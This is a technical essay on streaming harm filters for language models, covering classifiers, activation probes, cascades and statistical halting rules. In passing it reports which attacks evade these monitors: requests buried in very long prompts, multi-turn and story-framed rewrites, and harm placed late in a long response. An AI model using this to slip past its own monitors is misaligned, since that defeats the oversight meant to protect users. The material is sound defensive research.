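Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarises this as cutting successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. The rates differ by that much, but they are based on only 15 failures. If the two systems were equally easy to break and failures were independent, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time by chance. The longer search time is consistent with the difference in failure rates, but the 100-hour figure comes from one attack, and the attackers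 reported their own hours.

The systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work found that a system's strength depends largely on the strength of its classifiers. That is plausible, but some of the difference could come from how readily each model answered or how well it followed the attackers' instructions.

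I think the change in classifier is a bigger complication. The older system used a small internal model to check responses, while the new one used a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues had shown that larger classifiers resist attacks better, and that template classifiers do better than value heads. The exchange classifier was larger, had access to the prompt, and probably used a template, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from including the prompt. A fairer test would give the same classifier the response with and without the prompt, and guard the same model both times.

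Cunningham and colleagues attribute the 50% increase in compute to using the larger model on outputs. This is surprising because the 2025 estimate put reading outputs at about 3% of the classifiers' compute. Checking a stream may take much more compute than reading a finished response once, or caching may have reduced the compute needed for long prompts, making outputs a larger share of the total. Either way, an operator should measure compute on real streaming traffic before relying on an estimate from finished responses. Anthropic later reduced the compute with a cascade that uses an activation probe to select the exchanges that need the larger classifier.

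## Activation probes that score every token at low cost

An exchange classifier repeats much of the work of the guarded model, which has already turned every token into activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as input, so it needs no second model. Anthropic uses one to check every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google has added probes to Gemini.

### What a linear probe computes

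At each token, a linear probe takes the activations from one layer of the guarded model, or joins those from several layers into one long list ψ_t, and computes

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

The probe uses the same formula as a value head, but a value head sits on a separate model that has to process each token first, while the guarded model has already computed the probe's input. Training changes only w and b, so it doesn't affect the guarded model's answers. Scoring a token takes one extra multiplication and one extra addition for each number in ψ_t.

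Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with Google's open Gemma 3 models. For a probe that reads every layer of the 27B model, they count 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 377,000 operations per token. Using the 4B model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, at two operations per parameter. The second figure is right, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.9 billion parameters for the 4B model without its image encoder, which gives 7.8 billion operations.

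The first figure uses the wrong dimensions. The model listing in *Gemma explained*, which Ji (2025) published for Google, shows 62 layers with a width of 5,376, and a copy of the configuration file that a user posted on Hugging Face gives the same dimensions. The number 4,096 appears in the listing as the combined width of the attention heads inside each layer. The correct count is 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000 operations, so the separate classifier takes 12,000 times as many operations as the probe, not the 21,000 times that the published figures imply. This makes no difference to an operator, because scoring all 900 tokens of an answer with the probe takes about 600 million operations, less than a tenth of what the 4B classifier uses for a single token.

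Counting operations leaves out the time spent moving data, which matters mostly in training. At two bytes per number, the activations from all 62 layers for a 900-token answer take up about 600 megabytes, compared with about 10 for a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues found it much faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving them to disk, but its probes read only one layer.

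### Training on labels for whole exchanges

Anthropic's training data has one label per exchange, so a harmful label also covers the harmless opening. The probe therefore has the same problem as the value head. Cunningham and colleagues address this in two steps.

They first average the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

One odd token then has little effect. If the logits have been at −4 and a single token scores 8, the average rises only to −3.25. It takes six such tokens in a row to bring the average above zero. Smoothing therefore delays detection by a few tokens, or about a tenth of a second at 60 tokens a second.

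The second step is a loss that gives each position its own weight:

L = Σ_t w_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

These weights come from the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The constant τ sets how strongly the highest logits dominate. A very large τ weights all positions nearly equally, and a τ close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest logit. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. The table shows this calculation for a response with three positions.

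| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed logit | −4 | −3 | 5 |
| Score | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.993 |
| Weight | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 |
| Loss if the exchange is harmful | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.007 |
| Loss if the exchange is harmless | 0.018 | 0.049 | 5.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.008. With equal weights it would be 2.36, nearly all from the first two positions. Training would then raise the scores of an opening that may be innocent. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 5.00, compared with 1.69 under equal weights. The single confident false alarm gets almost the full penalty, which is appropriate because one flag can end the response.

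In the poaching example, 20 of 100 responses with the same opening go on to give the guide. Once the probe scores the guide highly, the opening has almost no weight in those 20 responses. In the 80 harmless ones, no position scores much higher than the rest, so the weights are roughly equal and training keeps lowering the opening's score. That score can settle near zero, whereas the ordinary loss would give 0.2. The probe learns something close to the boundary target without anyone marking the boundary.

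This depends on the probe already distinguishing the guide from the opening. If it scores every position in a harmful response at −4, all the weights are equal and training raises the opening's scores along with the rest. The loss also does little to reward early detection. Suppose a 900-token response turns harmful at token 200. A probe that gives −4 until then and 5 afterwards has a loss of about 0.007. If it instead stays at −4 until the last 25 tokens, the loss is about 0.02, although by then the user may have read nearly the whole guide.

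In use, the probe keeps a moving average instead of a 16-token window:

m_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · m_{t−1}

An exponential moving average stores one number where the window stores 16, but its sensitivity to a single token depends on α, the weight given to the newest logit. If the average is −4, a token with a logit of 8 raises it to −2.56 when α is 0.12, a value that averages over about as many tokens as the window does. When α is 0.5, the same token raises the average to 2, which is enough to trigger a filter with its threshold at zero.

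### What the recipe contributes

Cunningham and colleagues tested the method with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break Anthropic's filters, none of which had been used for training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe nearly matched their larger fine-tuned classifier, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and let through fewer attacks than a fine-tuned classifier about a third that size.

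Without smoothing or softmax weighting, the probe let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or much longer ones. Reading all layers gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. Using more than a quarter of the training set didn't help.

The test counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags the exchange at any point, even if the model has already produced most of the harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this may understate how often attacks succeed. For the same reason, the test can't detect the weakness in the loss described above, so an operator who shows text immediately should measure detection delay separately.

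The probe was most useful in combination with another classifier. Averaging its logit with that of the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the logits of two fine-tuned classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations, but a plain average was close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier. These two also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two fine-tuned classifiers did, so they tended to make different mistakes.

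A plausible reason is that a separate classifier has to decode a disguised request itself, while the guarded model must already have decoded it in order to answer. Consistent with this explanation, Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defend better than language models against attacks written in cipher.

### The production cascade

A cascade checks every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two fine-tuned classifiers. The smaller one checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger one, a Haiku classifier. The smaller classifier used a third as much compute per exchange, but because it ran on every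 exchange, it accounted for 77% of the cascade's total compute.

Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe removes that 77%. If a check by the Haiku classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the first cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The probe takes practically no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the new total is 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. The first cascade already used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, so the overall reduction is about fortyfold. A factor of three in that figure comes from a newer and better-optimised Haiku classifier, not from the probe.

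For each escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.15, so a strong classifier score can outweigh the probe's. If the classifier gives 1, the result is 2.1. The classifier does not affect the other 94.5% of exchanges, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier.

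Cunningham and colleagues ran the cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it. The cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic. Out of a million exchanges, it would escalate about 55,000 and refuse about 500. Their own version of Anthropic's 2025 system refused 0.073%, which is a fairer comparison than the one they make, with the 0.38-point increase in refusals from Anthropic's system. The exchange classifier refused slightly less than the cascade, at 0.038%.

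In about 198,000 attack queries, made over an estimated 1,736 hours of work, testers found one serious failure and no attack that got all eight test questions answered. That is 0.5 serious failures per 100,000 queries, the lowest rate of Anthropic's systems, compared with 0.9 for the exchange classifier. But at the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 queries would produce only 1.75 failures on average, and one or none about half the time. The results support the claim that the cascade takes much less compute and is no easier to break, but they don't show that it is harder to break. Nobody in the paid programme had fully broken the earlier two-classifier cascade either, yet experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

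Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether delivery pauses during escalation. If it doesn't, the user keeps receiving text until the second check finishes. The Haiku classifier's first check on a long conversation could take longer because it has to process the exchange from the beginning. An operator building a similar cascade could pause only the escalated responses, so about one user in 18 would notice any delay.

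### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes only on prompts and say they didn't investigate flagging a response partway through. The work still matters for output filters because it shows how a probe trained on short texts performs on very long ones.

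The training attacks were under 10,000 tokens long, while the long test prompts averaged over 900,000. In the long attacks, harmful requests were buried in a large amount of code. A linear probe that averages its logits over the whole prompt has almost no chance of detecting such a request. For example, if 100 tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999.

Using the highest moving average in the prompt finds the attacks, but a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that respond to a short harmful passage but not to every brief spike.

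The designs by Kramár and colleagues first pass each token's activations through a small neural network. An attention probe then takes a weighted average of the token scores, using the activations to set the weights in a way it learns during training. It has several "heads", each with its own weights, and adds up their results. The MultiMax design uses each head's highest token score instead of an average. The probe they selected for further tests combines the two approaches by computing attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and using the highest one.

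The table shows how this worked on long prompts. The last column is a weighted error over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
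| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs and found one as good as the selected probe. (The search did get feedback from some long prompts, so it was not a pure test of learning from short ones.)

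A halting filter behaves like the second row of the table, because it acts on the highest score reached so far. The same probe flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts, so the false-positive rate rose more than tenfold with length. An operator who sets a threshold on short answers should expect more wrong halts on long ones, unless the probe has been trained to resist isolated spikes. The windowed design is the closest to Anthropic's smoothing and also suits streaming. Attention probes can also run token by token, because each head needs only a running total of its weighted scores and a running total of its weights. Dividing the first total by the second gives the current average.

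Taking the highest average over short windows comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which also tested cascades with a probe as the first stage. That paper used softmax weights too, but to merge the token scores into a single prediction for the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues used the weights in the training loss instead, so that the probe could still make a separate prediction at every token.

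Kramár and colleagues' cascade clears a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Prompts with scores in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash for classification. At its best setting, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues say that this setting sends about 8% of prompts to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3%. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so either the escalated prompts are much shorter than average or the saving comes from a different setting.

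Letting the probe flag on its own is riskier for output than for prompts, because a mistaken halt cuts off a legitimate answer. In Anthropic's system, the larger classifier always contributes to the final score before an exchange is flagged. This adds very little compute because so few exchanges reach the larger classifier.

Deliberately disguised attacks remain a problem for both companies' methods, and Google's figures are more worrying. Google's selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

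### Kelp: a probe with a memory

Anthropic's probe scores each token separately and then smooths the results. *Kelp* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, instead learns what to remember. It keeps a list of numbers, s, that summarises the evidence so far. The starting value comes from a summary of the prompt, and after that each new token updates the list:

1. A small layer compresses the guarded model's activations for the new token.
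2. A "reset gate" decides how much of the old memory to consult, and Kelp combines this with the new token into a proposed memory, ŝ_t.
3. An "update gate", z, with values between 0 and 1, mixes the old and proposed memories:

s′_t = (1 − z) · s_{t−1} + z · ŝ_t

4. Kelp moves the result slightly further in the direction of the change, and a linear layer turns it into a score.

If one number in the memory is 0.2 and its proposed value is 0.9, an update gate of 0.1 gives 0.27 and a gate of 0.8 gives 0.76. This is a moving average whose α depends on the text, so strong evidence can register at once while weak evidence accumulates slowly. The Kelp paper describes the fourth step as a way to anticipate rising risk, but in use the step adds only 1/2,048 of the change, which would take 0.76 to 0.7603. Any advantage Kelp has probably doesn't come from this step.

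Besides the targets for the first and last tokens (10 of each), the training loss has two terms that discourage frequent changes in the score and any fall in the harmful score. (An engineer who copies the published formula for the last term should check its sign, because as printed it penalises rises unless it refers to the harmless class.)

The ablation is the most informative part of the work. The table gives F1 on responses to WildGuard prompts under two rules. The first judges a response by the score at its last token alone, and the second flags it if the score at any token crosses the threshold.

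| Version | Last token only | Any token |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 24.1 | 49.8 |
| With the memory | 84.3 | 50.9 |
| With the new loss | 66.7 | 41.2 |
| With both (Kelp) | 84.6 | 83.3 |

With the memory alone, the probe classifies finished responses well but is almost useless for streaming, because nothing in its training stops it from firing before the end. Adding the new loss fixes this. The loss made much less difference on S-Eval, another set of prompts, where the probe scored 90.1 in streaming with the memory alone and 92.5 with both.

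Kelp has 20 million trainable parameters, about 60 times as many as a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B. With Qwen3-8B as the guarded model, writing 1,024 tokens took 23.10 seconds with Kelp and 22.68 without, or about 0.4 milliseconds more per token. Kelp increased the time by 1.9% but the number of operations by only about 0.25%. Many small calculations that must run one after another use the hardware inefficiently, so an operator should time a probe in the real system rather than rely on operation counts.

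### Limits and independent tests

A probe requires access to the guarded model's activations. Developers who use a model through a commercial API receive only text, so only companies that run their own models and operators of open models can use probes, provided their serving software can expose the activations.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. Its weights apply to particular positions in particular layers, and those positions mean something else in the next version. Anthropic's experiments used a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, and the production system needed a new one for Sonnet 4.5. In principle, a separate text classifier can be reused with another model. Retraining a probe is quick (about an hour for Kelp on 9,000 examples), and the examples needn't come from the new model. Kelp did nearly as well on Qwen3-8B when trained on responses from the larger Qwen3-14B,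 but noticeably worse when trained on responses from Llama 3.1. Each new probe still needs its own threshold and tests.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, though they give no figure. The cascade should remove some of these false alarms, but it can't remove them all because the probe still supplies 55% of the final score. A service for chemists or biologists would need to measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic.

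Few independent tests exist, and two from 2026 address probes only in part. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested whether a probe's verdicts change with the batch size or numerical precision of the computer run, both of which slightly alter the activations. When the probe scored prompts, fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed. While the model was writing, these small differences sometimes changed which token it chose, and the probe's verdicts changed almost only where the text had changed. An operator who reruns a halted prompt to investigate may therefore get a different answer and a different verdict even if the probe is working correctly. The study recommends comparing verdicts example by example, because between half and eight ninths of the changes did not show up in overall accuracy.

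*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tested probes for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in seven models. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, simple measures of the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations better than the probes did. Harmful text is a different problem, since a model can be confident while writing a poaching guide. But the result is a reason to compare any new probe with the alternative that needs the least compute, as well as with other probes. Where the probes worked, the signal was already present before the first word of the answer. In a harm filter, such an early signal would suggest that the probe is classifying the prompt, as the first HaloGuard model did.

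## Turning token scores into a decision to halt

A filter that checks every token of a 1,000-token response has 1,000 chances to halt it by mistake. If each check on harmless text has a false-alarm probability of p, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a filter halts a response at the first token it flags, and its errors are independent across tokens. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless tokens, it halts about 1% of harmless 1,000-token responses. A classifier that is right about 99.9% of harmless tokens seems excellent, but it would halt 63% of those responses.

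Real checks are strongly correlated because each prefix is only one token longer than the last. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring scores from a detector of false statements. Given the paper's estimate of how long the correlation lasts, 1,000 such scores carry about as much information as 45 independent ones.

When token scores are correlated, false alarms come in runs. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless tokens, in runs of 20. The flagged tokens then fall into a twentieth as many responses as they would if the errors were independent, so the filter halts about 0.05% of harmless 1,000-token responses instead of 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, under any kind of dependence, the false-alarm rate per response is at least the rate per token and at most that rate times the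 number of tokens. In this example the range is 0.001% to 1%, so an operator has to measure the rate on whole responses.

Longer responses get more checks, so a filter with a fixed threshold halts more of them. With independent checks, the rate in this example is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 1% for 1,000 and 9.5% for 10,000. Correlation lowers all three figures, but the rate still rises with length. (The length-independent bound that Einbinder and colleagues proved requires an exact score.)

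The chance of a wrong halt also grows over a conversation. If a user receives ten harmless answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrongly halted, the chance of at least one wrong halt is 9.6%. An operator therefore has to decide whether a 1% limit on false alarms applies to each response or to each conversation before choosing a threshold.

### What each decision rule costs

The simplest rule halts at the first score above the threshold, and other rules wait for more evidence. Suppose a classifier gives the logits below to 14 tokens, and the harm begins at token 7. The logit of 3 at token 3 is a false alarm, perhaps caused by the word "overdose" in a sentence about preventing overdoses.

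| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −4 | 3 | −3 | −4 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

| Rule | Halts at token | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any logit above 0 | 3 | None (halts 4 tokens before the harm) |
| Three logits above 0 in total | 9 | 2 tokens |
| Running sum above 5 | 10 | 3 tokens |
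| Average of the latest six logits above 0 | 11 | 4 tokens |
| Three logits above 0 in a row | 14 | 7 tokens |

The running sum adds each new logit to the total, but never goes below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t)

It rises to 3 at the false alarm, drops back to 0 at the next token, and then goes 2, 1, 4, 6 once the harm begins.

If the text had stayed harmless after token 6, only the first rule would have halted it. The order in which the other four halt depends on their settings, but they also fail in different ways.

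Halting only after several flagged tokens in a row works badly when the classifier scores harmful text unevenly, as one trained on FineHarm does. The rule also gives little protection against false alarms that last 20 tokens.

Halting once the total number of flagged tokens reaches a limit handles uneven scores, but the count never goes down, so longer harmless responses are more likely to be halted. If each harmless token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above zero and being flagged, a rule that halts at the third flagged token stops 6% of harmless 900-token responses and 58% of harmless 3,000-token ones.

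Old alarms fade from a moving average, but earlier harmless text also takes a few tokens to fade, so the average is slower here than the running sum. The sum's weakness is that a single logit of 8 would push it past 5, whereas the counting rules would treat that token like any other flagged one.

Li and colleagues tested the total count on their Streaming Content Monitor by raising the required number of flagged tokens from 1 to 10. Precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. About 44% of the responses in their dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that the share of harmless responses wrongly halted fell from roughly 15% to between 1% and 2%. On a service where one response in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than one halt in ten would be correct even at the 10-token setting.

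An operator can also check less often. *PGuard* (2026) can compute a score only once every few tokens, and *C-SafeGen* (2026) waits until the model gives a high probability to a full stop or a new line, which suggests that a claim is ending. This saves computation, but it doesn't prevent false alarms that last longer than the gap between checks. For example, a filter that checks every tenth token still raises every false alarm that lasts 20 tokens.

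### The theory of when to stop

Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. For each new observation x, the test adds

ln( P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless) )

to a total, and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the limits are approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 1% and β at 10%, they are 4.5 and −2.3. If each harmful token adds 0.8 on average, the test needs about six tokens to reach the upper limit.

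*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to estimate how many tokens it takes to tell which of two language models predicts a text better. It cautions that a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back, which breaks the test's assumptions.

The lower limit is a problem for an output filter. Wald's test would declare the poaching response harmless somewhere in its first 200 tokens and stop checking before the guide began. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, never declares a response harmless. It goes back to zero and keeps watching:

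S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

This is the running sum from the example, where k was 0. Itkin sets k halfway between the average logits of harmless and harmful tokens, so that harmless text lowers the sum and harmful text raises it.

The choice of k matters a lot for long texts. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect jailbreaks that build up over several turns of a conversation, and sets k to the average for harmless conversations. Harmless turns then don't tend to lower the sum, so random variation makes it drift upwards. If turns vary independently, the sum averages about 2 standard deviations after 10 harmless turns, which a sensible threshold can allow for. It would average more than 20 after 900 harmless tokens.

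CUSUM's main attraction is that it comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare. If γ is the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence that each harmful token provides, the delay of any rule is at least about

ln(γ) / D

The minimum delay is proportional to the logarithm of the average number of tokens between false alarms, so reducing false alarms from one per 100 tokens to one per 100,000 multiplies the minimum delay by only 2.5. Doubling the evidence per token halves the minimum delay.

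Itkin's results also suggest that improving the score matters more than improving the rule. Of the 2,700 responses tested, 943 contained hallucinations. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. A simple linear score took 30.8 tokens on average to flag the hallucinations it caught. A better score reduced this to 17.9, and adding CUSUM reduced it by another 4.5 tokens.

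The learned detectors caught only 21% to 40% of hallucinations. They would catch even fewer at the stricter threshold needed for halting, because one false alarm per 100 tokens would cut off practically every 900-token answer. Harmful instructions may be easier to catch because they can run to hundreds of tokens, as in a guide for poachers, whereas the hallucinations averaged about 11.

### Guarantees for responses of any length

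Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, developed a test for stopping AI agents that are going to fail at a task. Applied to a harm filter, it would track the ratio

M_t = P(scores so far | harmful) / P(scores so far | harmless)

M_t behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the response is harmful. If the response is harmless and the odds are fair, the gambler's money stays at 1 on average, so it rarely gets very large. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M_t ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A filter that halts when M_t reaches 100 would halt at most 1% of harmless responses, however long they are.

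This guarantee holds only if the ratio is exact, and in practice a developer has to estimate it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the version that relies on the 1/α threshold. On maths answers from a small Mistral model, it exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at both the 5% and the 10% setting. Combining the ratio with CUSUM's reset also loses the guarantee, because the reset erases accumulated evidence against an alarm. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own method, which combines the two, lacks the guarantee.

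Sadhuka and colleagues also offer a version of E-valuator that sets the threshold from data, and found that it caught more failures than a plain threshold and caught them sooner. On FineHarm, however, Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold on the Streaming Content Monitor's scores caught more harmful responses than either version of E-valuator, and caught them earlier. On conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, scored by the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard, the data-based version caught the most but was slower. FineHarm is the closer match to a streaming filter, so an operator has good reason to start with the single threshold.

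### Choosing the threshold

A response is wrongly halted whenever its highest decision score exceeds the threshold, so those highest scores are the right data for choosing it. The procedure works for any of the decision rules:

1. Collect complete harmless responses from the service, none of them used to train the classifier. Responses that an earlier filter cut short don't show how high the score would have gone.
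2. Run the filter over each response and record its highest decision score. For a moving average, this is the highest average. For a rule that needs three flagged tokens in total, it is the third-highest token score.
3. Sort these values and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of responses exceeds it.

With 2,000 responses and a 1% target, the obvious choice lets 20 exceed the threshold. Conformal risk control, one of the methods that Schirmer and colleagues use, requires

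(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where k is the number that exceed it and n is the number of responses. This allows 19. It guarantees the target on average over many possible calibration sets, but an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low. An operator who wants 95% confidence in the threshold from this particular set can allow only 12.

That confidence also requires at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − target) harmless responses, which works out to 299 for a 1% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target. With only that many, the threshold has to be the highest score in the set. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% target, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm.

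These guarantees assume that live traffic resembles the calibration set. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions planted in its data. The thresholds were set to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, but the actual rates were 18.7% to 20%. For the monitor at 18.7%, sampling alone had a less than 0.2% chance of producing such a large gap, so the test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks.

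This check is needed even when a classifier is accurate in general. Another of Gao's monitors scored a random harmful run higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time, but it caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

The operator should also check the false-positive rate for each subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those from the much harder GPQA. A service could therefore meet its overall target while still blocking many legitimate questions from research chemists.

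Checking false halts by response length is easy, but correcting for length is harder because the filter doesn't know how long a response will be. The operator could raise the threshold as the response goes on, allowing half the permitted false halts in the first 500 tokens and the other half in all later tokens. Harm late in a response would then be harder to catch, and an attacker could exploit this by asking for a long introduction. Schirmer and colleagues leave thresholds that vary by position to future work.

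The last check is to score live traffic without acting on the verdicts, as Anthropic did with its cascade. Every response runs to its end, so reviewers can see whether a halt would have been right. If harmful responses are rare, the share of traffic the filter flags also gives a rough upper limit on its false-positive rate, without any labeling. A precise estimate takes a lot of traffic. At a true flag rate of 0.1%, 10,000 responses produce about 10 flags, give or take 3, while 100,000 produce about 100, give or take 10.

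The operator has to repeat this check when the guarded model or its users change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after such a shift. The repeated-look problem also arises here, because an operator who checks the false-positive rate every day and reacts to the first bad result will eventually react to a chance fluctuation. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proposes an alarm for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, with a false-alarm limit that holds however often the operator looks.

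### What to do with middling scores

A filter can send text with middling scores to a second classifier that uses more computation, as Kramár and colleagues did for prompts with a two-threshold cascade. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more text to the second classifier, which increases total computation. SafeDream starts a further analysis when its running sum passes a set fraction of the alarm level. PGuard can send everything its first stage flags to a separate model that reasons about the content. Schirmer and colleagues also list human review, but a reviewer takes far too long to judge a response that is still streaming.

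Both thresholds can come from the same sorted list. Setting the lower threshold so that 100 of the 2,000 responses exceed it would send 5% of harmless responses to the second classifier. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed one in ten of those, the filter would halt 0.5% of harmless responses.

The operator could also slow the display while the second check runs. If the model writes 60 tokens a second and the display drops to 10, the model is 150 tokens ahead of the user after three seconds. The filter can then judge a doubtful sentence together with what follows it. Ten tokens a second is about six words a second, which is faster than most people read, so many users wouldn't have to wait.

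A second check helps when the first classifier has low confidence about what the text means or how it will continue. It helps less with text that the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* labels "controversial", where a larger classifier only adds delay unless it has the operator's own policy.

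## Chunk size, held-back text and latency

Text keeps reaching the user after the point where a decision rule would fire. Suppose the guarded model writes 60 tokens a second, the filter checks the response in chunks of 30 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. Three delays separate the first harmful token from the halt. First, the classifier may need to process some of the harmful text before its score crosses the threshold, which is the detection delay. The filter then waits for the current chunk to fill. Finally, the model continues writing while the classifier runs.

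In asynchronous mode all of this text is already on the screen. Counting from the first harmful token, the user sees

d + w + v·T tokens

Here d is the detection delay, v is the writing speed and T is the time one check takes. w is the number of tokens from the one that pushes the score over the threshold to the last one in its chunk, inclusive, so it lies between 1 and the chunk size c.

In the example, the model writes 60 × 0.2 = 12 tokens during each check. If the classifier recognises the harm at its first token, d is 0. The user then sees 1 + 12 = 13 tokens if that token is the last in its chunk and 30 + 12 = 42 if it is the first. The average is 27.5, or about 17 words.

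Detection is usually slower than that. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) timed three filters that score every token, using the same 813 harmful responses as the StreamGuard timing test. The median delay was 5 to 7 tokens with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe responses, and 8 to 17 tokens at 1%. These medians exclude the harmful responses that the filters missed, which were about 40% to 50% of the total at the 1% setting.

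### What holding text back costs

In buffered mode, the first text appears once the first chunk is full and has passed its check. This adds about

c/v + T = 30/60 + 0.2 = 0.7 seconds

If the model takes half a second to produce its first token, the user waits 1.2 seconds in all.

Later chunks add almost nothing. The second chunk is full at 1.0 seconds and passes at 1.2, the third passes at 1.7, and so on, at the same pace as the model writes. A 900-token answer finishes after 15.2 seconds instead of 15. This works because a check (0.2 seconds) takes less time than a chunk takes to fill (0.5). For n chunks, the delay at the end of the answer is

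T + (n − 1) · max(0, T − c/v)

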